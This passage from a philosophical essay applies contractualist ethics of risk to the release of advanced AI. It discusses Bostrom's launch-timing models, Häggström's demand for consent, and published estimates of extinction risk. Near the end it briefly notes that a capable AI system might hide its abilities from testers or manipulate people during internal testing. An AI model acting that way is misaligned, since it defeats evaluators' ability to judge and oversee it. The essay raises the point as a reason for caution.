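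Philosophers have also questioned inferences from single choices to a series of choices. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* (2017) replies to Dougherty that separately permissible risks may together amount to an impermissible act. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, disputes similar principles in Joe Horton's argument about the villain's lottery tickets and shows that they cause the same problem in cases without risk. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, draws on both ex ante and ex post perspectives and is reluctant to forbid repeated small risks, even though some of the harms will surely happen.

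If each release can be permissible while the series is not, the makers still need to know which release to refuse. Contractualists can answer by choosing a principle that limits the total risk. Keeping the combined risk of 35 releases to 2% would limit each release to a risk of about one in 1,700.

Considering a series of decisions can also seem to favour ex ante discounting. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would then prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive for ordinary gambles, because wins and losses tend to average out. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that the long-run argument for maximising expected utility depends on which gambles come up.

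In her example, Satan offers humanity the same bet every fifty years. If his coin lands on tails, everyone suffers excruciating pain until the next offer, and if it lands on heads, he creates an astronomical number of happy planets. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly not land on heads in 20 million tosses. With a large enough prize, each bet still has a positive expected value, yet people who always accept will almost certainly get nothing but a billion years of torture. A series of extinction gambles instead brings frequent gains and one unrecoverable loss, but there too people have no long run in which to break even.

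### Rounding small risks down to zero

Because of bets like Satan's, some philosophers recommend ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold. They call this discounting too, but it is different from ex ante discounting.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that if people ignore risks below a threshold, what they may do can depend on how they describe a risk. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting civilians. Each ignores any possibility less likely than 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he may not fire. If Doris's malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people inside and the other with 101, and each has a 0.2% chance of being hit. Doris ignores both possibilities and may fire. Similarly, the makers in Release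 could bring each risk below a threshold by listing separately the ways the technology might kill everyone.

Barrington adds that someone who follows such a rule will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of something bad and an equal risk of something far worse. Makers whose technology already falls below the risk threshold would have no reason to make it safer. Repeated releases make the problem worse, because a threshold of 0.3% would permit any number of releases that each carry a 0.2% risk, and after 347 of them humanity would probably be extinct.

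Kosonen argues against ex ante Pareto principles using the idea that small probabilities may be ignored. As Barrington reports the argument, a risk may be small enough for each individual to ignore but too large for the group to ignore, so an option can be better for each person but worse overall. For example, if eight billion people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, thousands of deaths are practically certain. The argument does not help in Release, where everyone shares one risk, because if each person may ignore that risk, so may the group.

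In *Absolutist AI*, a later paper on building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, Barrington (2023) suggests rounding expected harms instead of probabilities. A one-in-a-million risk of killing one person might then round to zero while the same risk of killing billions does not. This is a clear improvement, but a contractualist who refuses to add up deaths can't use it, because each person's expected loss of 21 minutes may round to zero in Release as easily as in any other case.

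Barrington also notes that someone could split a certain killing into n acts, each with a 1/n chance of killing, and rounding would excuse each one. He suggests rounding more finely as an agent's past risks add up. If several companies were releasing technologies, each would have to count the risks the others had already taken.

### Waiting to find out

Suppose the makers think there is a 2% chance that a hidden flaw makes the technology fatal, and that otherwise it is safe. To someone with 40 years left, a safe technology is worth two years of good life in total, or about 18 days for each year of use. A year of tests would show for certain whether the flaw exists.

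| Choice | Expected gain for a person with 40 years left |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release now | 424 days |
| Test for a year, then release if safe | 698 days |

Waiting gives up about 18 days of benefit but avoids an expected loss of 292 days, so immediate release leaves the person 274 days worse off in expectation. The makers cannot answer the person's complaint by showing that the technology is better than nothing.

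Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out an early version of the idea in 1974, for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Waiting has option value here because makers who wait can still release the technology next year, while those who release a fatal one can't withdraw it. If they could withdraw it as soon as the flaw appeared, when each person had lost only a month, the expected loss from immediate release would be about 15 hours, far less than the 18 days lost by waiting. Using the technology would then be the best way to test it.

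The tests would be worth a year's delay even if they caught only one fatal flaw in 16. But option value doesn't justify waiting forever. If each year of testing has a 50% chance of revealing a flaw that exists, three years without finding one lower the risk to roughly one in 400. At that point, a fourth year of delay would do slightly more harm than it was likely to prevent.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) applies this to regulators, arguing that when they lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should buy an option to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes the price of that option as a premium for freezing the status quo while people learn more. For most people in the example, the premium is 18 days.

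A patient who will die within the year unless the technology is released loses far more by waiting. This patient's complaint against waiting is worth about 39 years, while everyone else's complaint against immediate release is worth nine months, so an ex ante contractualist who compares complaints one by one has to release the technology now. If nobody yet knows who will fall ill, the same danger only adds to what each person expects to lose by waiting. A one-in-1,000 chance of dying during the delay from something the technology would have cured is an expected loss of about 14 days for each person, which is not enough to make immediate release the better choice.

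### Paying for the risk

If the makers can neither avoid a risk nor learn more about it, they might still compensate the people it harms. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims should be compensated after the injury. Suppose ten million people under flight paths each run a one-in-a-million risk of being injured by falling debris, and Jeb, the Amish farmer, loses his left arm this way. Under one principle, every injured person receives $500,000, which Endörfer stipulates is enough to make up for the harm. Under another, each of the ten million receives 50 cents in advance, and the injured receive nothing more.

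Each scheme has an expected value of 50 cents per person and should cost about $5 million. If the advance payment rises to a dollar, anyone who cares only about expected value should prefer that scheme. Jeb would then receive a dollar and have no further claim, which Endörfer calls callous.

A defender of the ex ante view could say that people still have a duty to help Jeb because he is badly hurt. Endörfer replies that if this duty is worth as much to Jeb as the $500,000, it also weakens his complaint on the ex post view, which can then permit air travel and is no longer implausibly strict. If the duty covers only a trip to the hospital, Endörfer argues, it is still callous to leave him with nothing else when more help would burden other people little.

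The defender can give a better reply by appealing to risk aversion. Most people would give up 50 cents for a guarantee of $500,000 if they lost an arm. Endörfer responds that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, but contractualists do not add up the contributors' burdens, and a billion travellers could fund it by paying $100 each.

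But the same $100 billion could pay everyone $9,999.50 in advance and still leave $500,000 for each injured person. Anyone even moderately averse to risk should prefer that, so on any given budget an ex ante contractualist can object to a scheme that leaves the injured with nothing. A narrower version of Endörfer's objection remains. On this account, Jeb gets the money because people in his position would have wanted insurance, but it seems his injury should be reason enough.

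On the ex post view, full compensation removes the victim's complaint, so risky activities can go ahead if someone pays for the injuries. Endörfer recognises limits to this. Nobody may point a six-chambered gun loaded with five bullets at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, however much they offer to pay afterwards, and no payment can make up for death.

### When nobody is left to pay

A catastrophe in Release would leave nobody to pay compensation or collect it, and the same is true of Morgan-Knapp's victims' fund. The charge of callousness concerns how people treat a victim who survives, so it loses its force here. The only remaining option is payment in advance, which Endörfer thinks is inadequate for Jeb.

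An ex post contractualist can no longer use Endörfer's way of making the view less strict, and has to rely on Endörfer's threshold of near-certain harm. A single release with a 2% chance of catastrophe is far below that threshold. But under a general permission for such releases, the chance of catastrophe would reach 99% after 228 of them, so an ex post contractualist also has to decide whether to judge the single release or the general permission.

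Advance payments would be affordable only for very small risks. US regulators value each one-in-a-million reduction in a person's risk of death at roughly $10. At that rate, compensating eight billion people for a one-in-a-million risk would cost $80 billion. Compensating them for a 2% risk would cost $200,000 each, or $1.6 quadrillion in total, which is more than ten times the world's annual economic output. People in poorer countries might accept less, but the makers could probably raise such a sum only from the technology itself. Those payments would arrive only if the release went well, so they are already part of b, the benefit that each person weighs against the risk.

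Liability also normally gives companies a reason to be careful, but not when no court would survive the accident. The makers would die with everyone else, which gives them some motive for caution, but they may also have much more to gain than their customers. If success is worth two good years to a founder with 40 years left, the founder should accept a risk of up to 4.8%. For a customer of the same age who would gain 100 days, the limit is 0.7%. The founder could narrow this gap by sharing the gains, but the threat of damages after a catastrophe would not.

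## Applying the reasoning to advanced AI, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compared the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease who would otherwise die within months.

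Both comparisons fit the rule that a gamble is in someone's interest when p is smaller than b/(b + h). They lead to opposite conclusions because the benefits differ so much. Jumping the bridge would save a passenger five minutes. The heart patient has only months to lose and years of good health to gain, so can sensibly accept a large risk of dying during the operation. Whether advanced AI is more like the jump or the operation depends on how much it would benefit people if it went well and how long they would live without it.

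Häggström points out three differences between the taxi and GPT-5. With GPT-5, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people at risk, whereas the driver asks his passengers. Häggström thinks all three oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver. That seems right about the missing estimate and permission, but the greater stakes are less clear-cut because the possible benefits are also much larger than the taxi's five minutes.

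### A model with a 97% risk

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He stresses that these people are already in danger, since about 170,000 of them die every day and the rest will die within decades.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

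(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If success added only 20 years, it would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

In the model, a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value extra years this way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. In a later model he uses a curve from health economics on which each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. If the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74, as on that curve, the limit in the simple model falls only to about 93%.

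### When to launch

Most of Bostrom's later models are about when to launch. During a delay, people keep dying of ordinary causes, but safety researchers have more time to reduce the risk. The table gives the best waiting time for the average person in the basic version.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
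| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, people gain little by waiting.

Other assumptions can change these results. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, a 50% risk that never falls is no longer worth taking. It becomes worth taking again if life after a successful launch is twice as good.

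Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once a finished system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He cautions that nobody controls the timing, and that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not, all things considered, endorse concern only for existing people, but thought it might form part of a more plausible view.

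Some readers complained that Bostrom gives no probability for other routes to a longer life, such as medical progress without superintelligence. He agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a longer wait. The omission also matters to a contractualist, because such a third option might be better for everyone.

### Who gains and who loses

Bostrom looks for the choice that gives the existing population the most years of life, adjusted in various ways. His argument is not contractualist, because an average can rise while some people lose, and a contractualist has to check whether each person gains. An ex ante contractualist can still accept his focus on existing people, at least where extinction is concerned, because people who never exist have no complaint. They can also accept that the risk of death from AI is less bad for someone who would soon die anyway.

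Suppose first that success would add ten years to everyone's life.

| Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk for ten more years | Expected change at a 20% risk | Highest acceptable risk for a total of 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | Gain of 7 years | 99.6% |
| 20 | 33% | Gain of 4 years | 98.6% |
| 40 | 20% | None | 97.1% |
| 60 | 14% | Loss of 4 years | 95.7% |

At a 20% risk, the person with 60 years left has a 4-year complaint against the launch, and the person with 5 years left has a 7-year complaint against withholding the technology. If we compare complaints one by one, the makers should go ahead, although young people can expect to lose. The young person's complaint becomes stronger only when the risk exceeds 23.5%.

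A young person who expected no benefit would have an even stronger complaint. With 60 years left, this person would lose 12 years in expectation at a 20% risk, so the makers would have to withhold the technology. The risk limit for release falls to about 13%. People might expect no benefit because they are too poor to get the treatments or because they don't want them. One reader pointed out that many people, religious or not, find biological immortality repellent, so b could even be negative for them.

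If success gives everyone 1,400 more years of life, nearly all of this conflict disappears. Even a newborn with 80 years ahead would gain at any risk below 94%. The ex ante Pareto principle would then support a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone, if the only alternative were never to launch.

People would still disagree about when to launch. Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and each person has a constant yearly chance of dying that matches their life expectancy. Someone with 5 years left does best if the makers launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left does best if they wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%.

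If the makers have to choose between those two dates, waiting would deprive the person with 5 years left of about 600 expected years, because that person will probably die before the launch. Launching immediately would deprive the person with 60 years left of about 300. Comparing complaints one by one therefore favours an immediate launch, even though that launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Maximising the average would favour waiting.

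Comparing complaints looks even worse when access is unequal. One reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. Spread over eight billion people, their extra years come to about four and a half hours each, so average life expectancy would rise only if the risk were below one in 78,000. But each billionaire with 40 years left stands to gain 1,360 years, and nobody else has more than a normal lifespan to lose. At any risk up to 94%, the billionaires' complaints against withholding the technology are stronger than the complaints against using it from other people with 40 years left.

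A contractualist could reply that missing out on a thousand extra years is a lighter burden than dying with 40 years to go. Bostrom discusses a similar "full cup" view, that life beyond about 70 adds little, but rejects it because most of what makes old age unattractive today would no longer apply. The reply would not solve the problem anyway, because a billionaire's complaint would still prevail up to a risk of one in three even if all those extra centuries counted for no more than 40 ordinary years. As in the case of the one dying patient, the problem arises because the complaints of the other eight billion people are not added up. Morgan-Knapp's rule that nobody may expect to be worse off would at least force the billionaires to share the benefits.

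Some readers disagreed about whether people who die for lack of a cure have any complaint against those who delay it. One argued that when medical progress slows, people miss out on a benefit but nobody harms them. Another replied that a government that forcibly stops AI companies from finding cures is like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. For a contractualist, the patient has a complaint in either case, but how the loss comes about can also matter, and the companies that launch advanced AI could kill people who would otherwise have lived.

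### Killing 97% of people

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of extinction in his model could also represent the expected share of people who die. One reader applied this to a case in which somebody could give a randomly chosen 3% of the population another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, as it would if the launch had a 97% chance of killing everyone.

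The reader expected nearly everyone to find this plan abhorrent, but argued that the gamble is worse. Under the plan, the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave no survivors. The reader concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should like the gamble less than the plan.

Bostrom gave two answers. He thinks killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are the same. He also observes that the killing would leave people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians. The first answer is weak if the developers know the odds, because they would then be doing more than letting technology advance. The second distinguishes the two plans, but makes the gamble better only in that everyone would probably die together if it failed.

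The example is more awkward for an ex ante contractualist than for Bostrom, who does not claim that life expectancy settles the matter. Both plans improve everyone's prospects, so the ex ante Pareto principle supports either of them over doing nothing. If someone had to draw the names first and then kill those people, Frick could condemn the killing with his Decomposition Test, because the people drawn could object when the killers came. If the machine killed a random 97% as soon as the makers switched it on, the test would have no later act to rule out. The reader's point about rebuilding does not strengthen anyone's complaint, though Frick could count it under the value of humanity's survival.

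The reader also applied the comparison to the models in which the launch date can be chosen. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. At the outset, each person can then expect to live 774 more years. With eight billion people alive, a 32% risk amounts to about 2.5 billion expected deaths, and the reader doubted that anyone would accept that many certain deaths for the sake of the survivors.

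### What people want for themselves

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies to Bostrom that most people care about many things besides the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He regards it as unacceptably paternalistic to say that people are confused about what they really want when a 95% chance that everyone dies is at stake.

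Aaronson's Faust parameter gives some support to this. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about life expectancy should accept a risk of up to 20% for ten more years. For such a person, a limit of 2%, which is Aaronson's, would mean that AI was worth less than ten extra months of life. Aaronson also hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers, so he presumably expects more from it than that and gives great weight to things that this calculation omits. Häggström gives no figure for his own limit but says that it is far below the present risk.

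The formula omits concern for later generations, and even a little such concern can make the best delay much longer. A reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. The remaining risk drops from about 19% to 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

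Another reader objected that Bostrom's reasoning would have led any earlier generation to risk everything for a small chance of immortality. A contractualist cannot say that such a generation would have wronged us, because we would not exist if the gamble had failed. But contractualists can consider what living people want for their children and for the world after them. Bostrom replies that younger people also love parents and grandparents who would benefit from an early launch, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. That may be true of concern for living relatives, but nothing similar offsets people's hopes for descendants who are not yet born.

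### Asking people first

A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that is clearly in the patient's interest, because the patient may have reasons the surgeon doesn't know about and is entitled to decide what happens to their own body. Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent at all. In the online discussion, Bostrom said he was only analysing the trade-offs to inform a decision, whoever ought to make it, and that in the surgery comparison the patient presumably has the final say.

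A patient can refuse an ordinary operation without preventing others from having it. In Release, however, superintelligence exposes everyone to the same gamble, so one person can stay out only if the makers withhold the technology from everybody.

Häggström draws on Hansson's dilemma about informed consent. If every affected person has a veto, hardly any project that affects many people can go ahead, and the technological progress that made people richer would stop. If people have anything less than a veto, Hansson thinks this should not be called informed consent, because individuals have no right to opt out. Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, does not suit large engineering projects. For superintelligence he asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests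 that at least a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree.

A majority vote for a gamble would not mean that everyone had accepted it. If 60% of eight billion people voted in favour, 3.2 billion would still have said no or abstained. Children, who have the most years to lose, would have no vote. The vote would be a fair way to settle a disagreement, which is valuable, but it is different from having each person's permission.

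Contractualists have never required everyone's actual agreement, so an unreasonable refusal is not a veto. They also need not treat a majority's approval as enough, because the minority may have strong complaints. If a gamble is in someone's interest, that is evidence that they could not reasonably object to it, but they could still object to a principle that lets a company decide for them without asking.

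The strength of that objection depends partly on how much people would lose by waiting for a vote. Suppose a worldwide vote delays the launch by a year, the risk is 2%, and success adds ten years to each life. Someone with 40 years left has about a one in 40 chance of dying before the launch, which amounts to an expected loss of roughly 80 days of life. That is a moderate loss in exchange for a say in whether to risk everyone's life. Someone with only months to live could lose the entire ten years, and would have a strong complaint against holding the vote.

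### Whose probability counts

Published estimates of the risk vary far more than the limits in these examples. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of 50% from both Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Paul Christiano, who helped create the training technique behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%.

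*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a 2023 estimate of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also reports a survey from 2023 in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Häggström judged in 2025 that the risk was well above 10 percent.

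Others put the risk much lower. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson estimates a 2% chance that superintelligence destroys humanity. This is separate from his Faust parameter, the risk he would accept. He says, with some irony, that he took the geometric mean of the 50% his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends might. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a leading argument for existential risk from AI, and notes that such doubts may strengthen the case for working on poverty or global health instead.

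These figures do not all describe the same event. Amodei's figure covers misuse by people and states as well as failures of the AI itself, and a catastrophe for civilisation might leave survivors. For simplicity, suppose that each figure is the chance that everyone dies, and that success adds ten years to the life of someone with 40 years left.

| Estimate of the risk | Source of the estimate | Expected change in years of life |
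|---|---|---|
| 2% | Aaronson | Gain of 9 |
| 10% | Amodei, lower end | Gain of 5 |
| 20% | Bengio | None |
| 25% | Amodei, upper end | Loss of 2.5 |
| 50% | Hinton and Christiano | Loss of 15 |

Amodei's own range includes both risks that would make the gamble a good one and risks that would make it a bad one. Averaging the estimates does not remove the problem, because the result depends on which average is used. The geometric mean of 50% and 0.1% is about 2%, well below this person's limit of 20%, while the arithmetic mean is about 25%, which is above it.

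The benefit is just as uncertain. If success meant 1,400 years of life, every estimate in the table would favour the launch. But someone who doubts that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone has a similar reason to doubt that it will soon abolish ageing. A low estimate of p therefore often goes with a low estimate of b, so it would be a mistake to combine a sceptic's estimate of the risk with an enthusiast's estimate of the benefit.

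An ex ante contractualist could let each person use their own estimate of the risk. The most pessimistic person would then tend to have the strongest complaint, and a sufficiently pessimistic person would have something close to a veto. Using the AI makers' estimate would tend to understate complaints, because the makers profit from a low estimate. If complaints depend on what people are in a position to know, everyone's complaint should rest on the best estimate the shared evidence supports. That standard is sensible, but experts with access to much of the same evidence still disagree about the risk.

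Häggström answers that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. He argues that they can't do so with their current tests. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and a capable system might hide its abilities from testers. Developers also have to run the system internally to test it, which is already dangerous if it is good at manipulating people.

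Bostrom's point about the people who die every day is a reason not to put the whole burden of proof on developers. A dying patient might ask why advocates of delay don't have to prove that delay is safer. But developers create the danger, know the most about it and have the most to gain. These are good reasons to make them justify their estimate of the risk to everyone else, even if nobody can expect certainty.

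AI developers are aware of the danger but have not stopped. Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk has indicated that he is taking part in the race because it would happen without him. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Häggström discusses alongside Bostrom's paper, Amodei describes many ways in which AI could go badly wrong but insists on pressing ahead, concluding, "We have no time to lose". A contractualist principle of restraint would apply to all companies, though any of them can make Musk's excuse.

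### Would going faster be safer?

Another argument for speed, from economics, concerns humanity's survival rather than the length of individual lives. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological development may temporarily raise the risk of catastrophe but will usually lower the chance that one ever occurs.

In their simplest model, each level of technology carries a yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 1% yearly risk to reach a safe one. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is 61%. If technology advances twice as fast and the stage lasts 25 years, the chance is 78%. Stopping partway through would make a catastrophe certain eventually, because the 1% risk would recur every year. If no safe stage exists, a catastrophe is eventually certain however fast technology advances.

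Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect a safe stage. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they are willing to give up more for safety. With good policy, the yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall.

They acknowledge that the argument assumes all technologies speed up together. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technologies accelerate, faster progress can turn a path that humanity might have survived into one that ends in certain catastrophe. People who fear that AI is advancing faster than research on its safety have a very similar worry. The argument is also weaker when the danger comes from the step to a new technology, as it does in Release. If a step carries a fixed risk, taking it sooner does not change that risk, and never taking it avoids the risk.

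*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) combines both kinds of danger in a model of an AI laboratory that can pause. During a pause the laboratory takes no new steps, but people remain exposed to the systems that already exist. If those systems pose a risk of 0.05% a month and safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk. If research reduces that monthly risk by about 10% each month, the pause adds about 0.35 points, and what researchers learn also makes the later steps safer. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on how much researchers learn during it.

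An ex ante contractualist can use only part of this. A person can complain about what the danger means for their own life, but not about humanity's chances over thousands of years. Living people therefore still have a stake in any danger that a new technology would remove. If they face a 1% yearly risk of extinction for the next 20 years, their chance of dying that way is about 18%, and a launch that carried a one-off risk of 5% but ended the danger would make them all safer. If the yearly risk is only 0.1%, their chance over 20 years is about 2%, and the same launch would more than double their risk of dying in a catastrophe.
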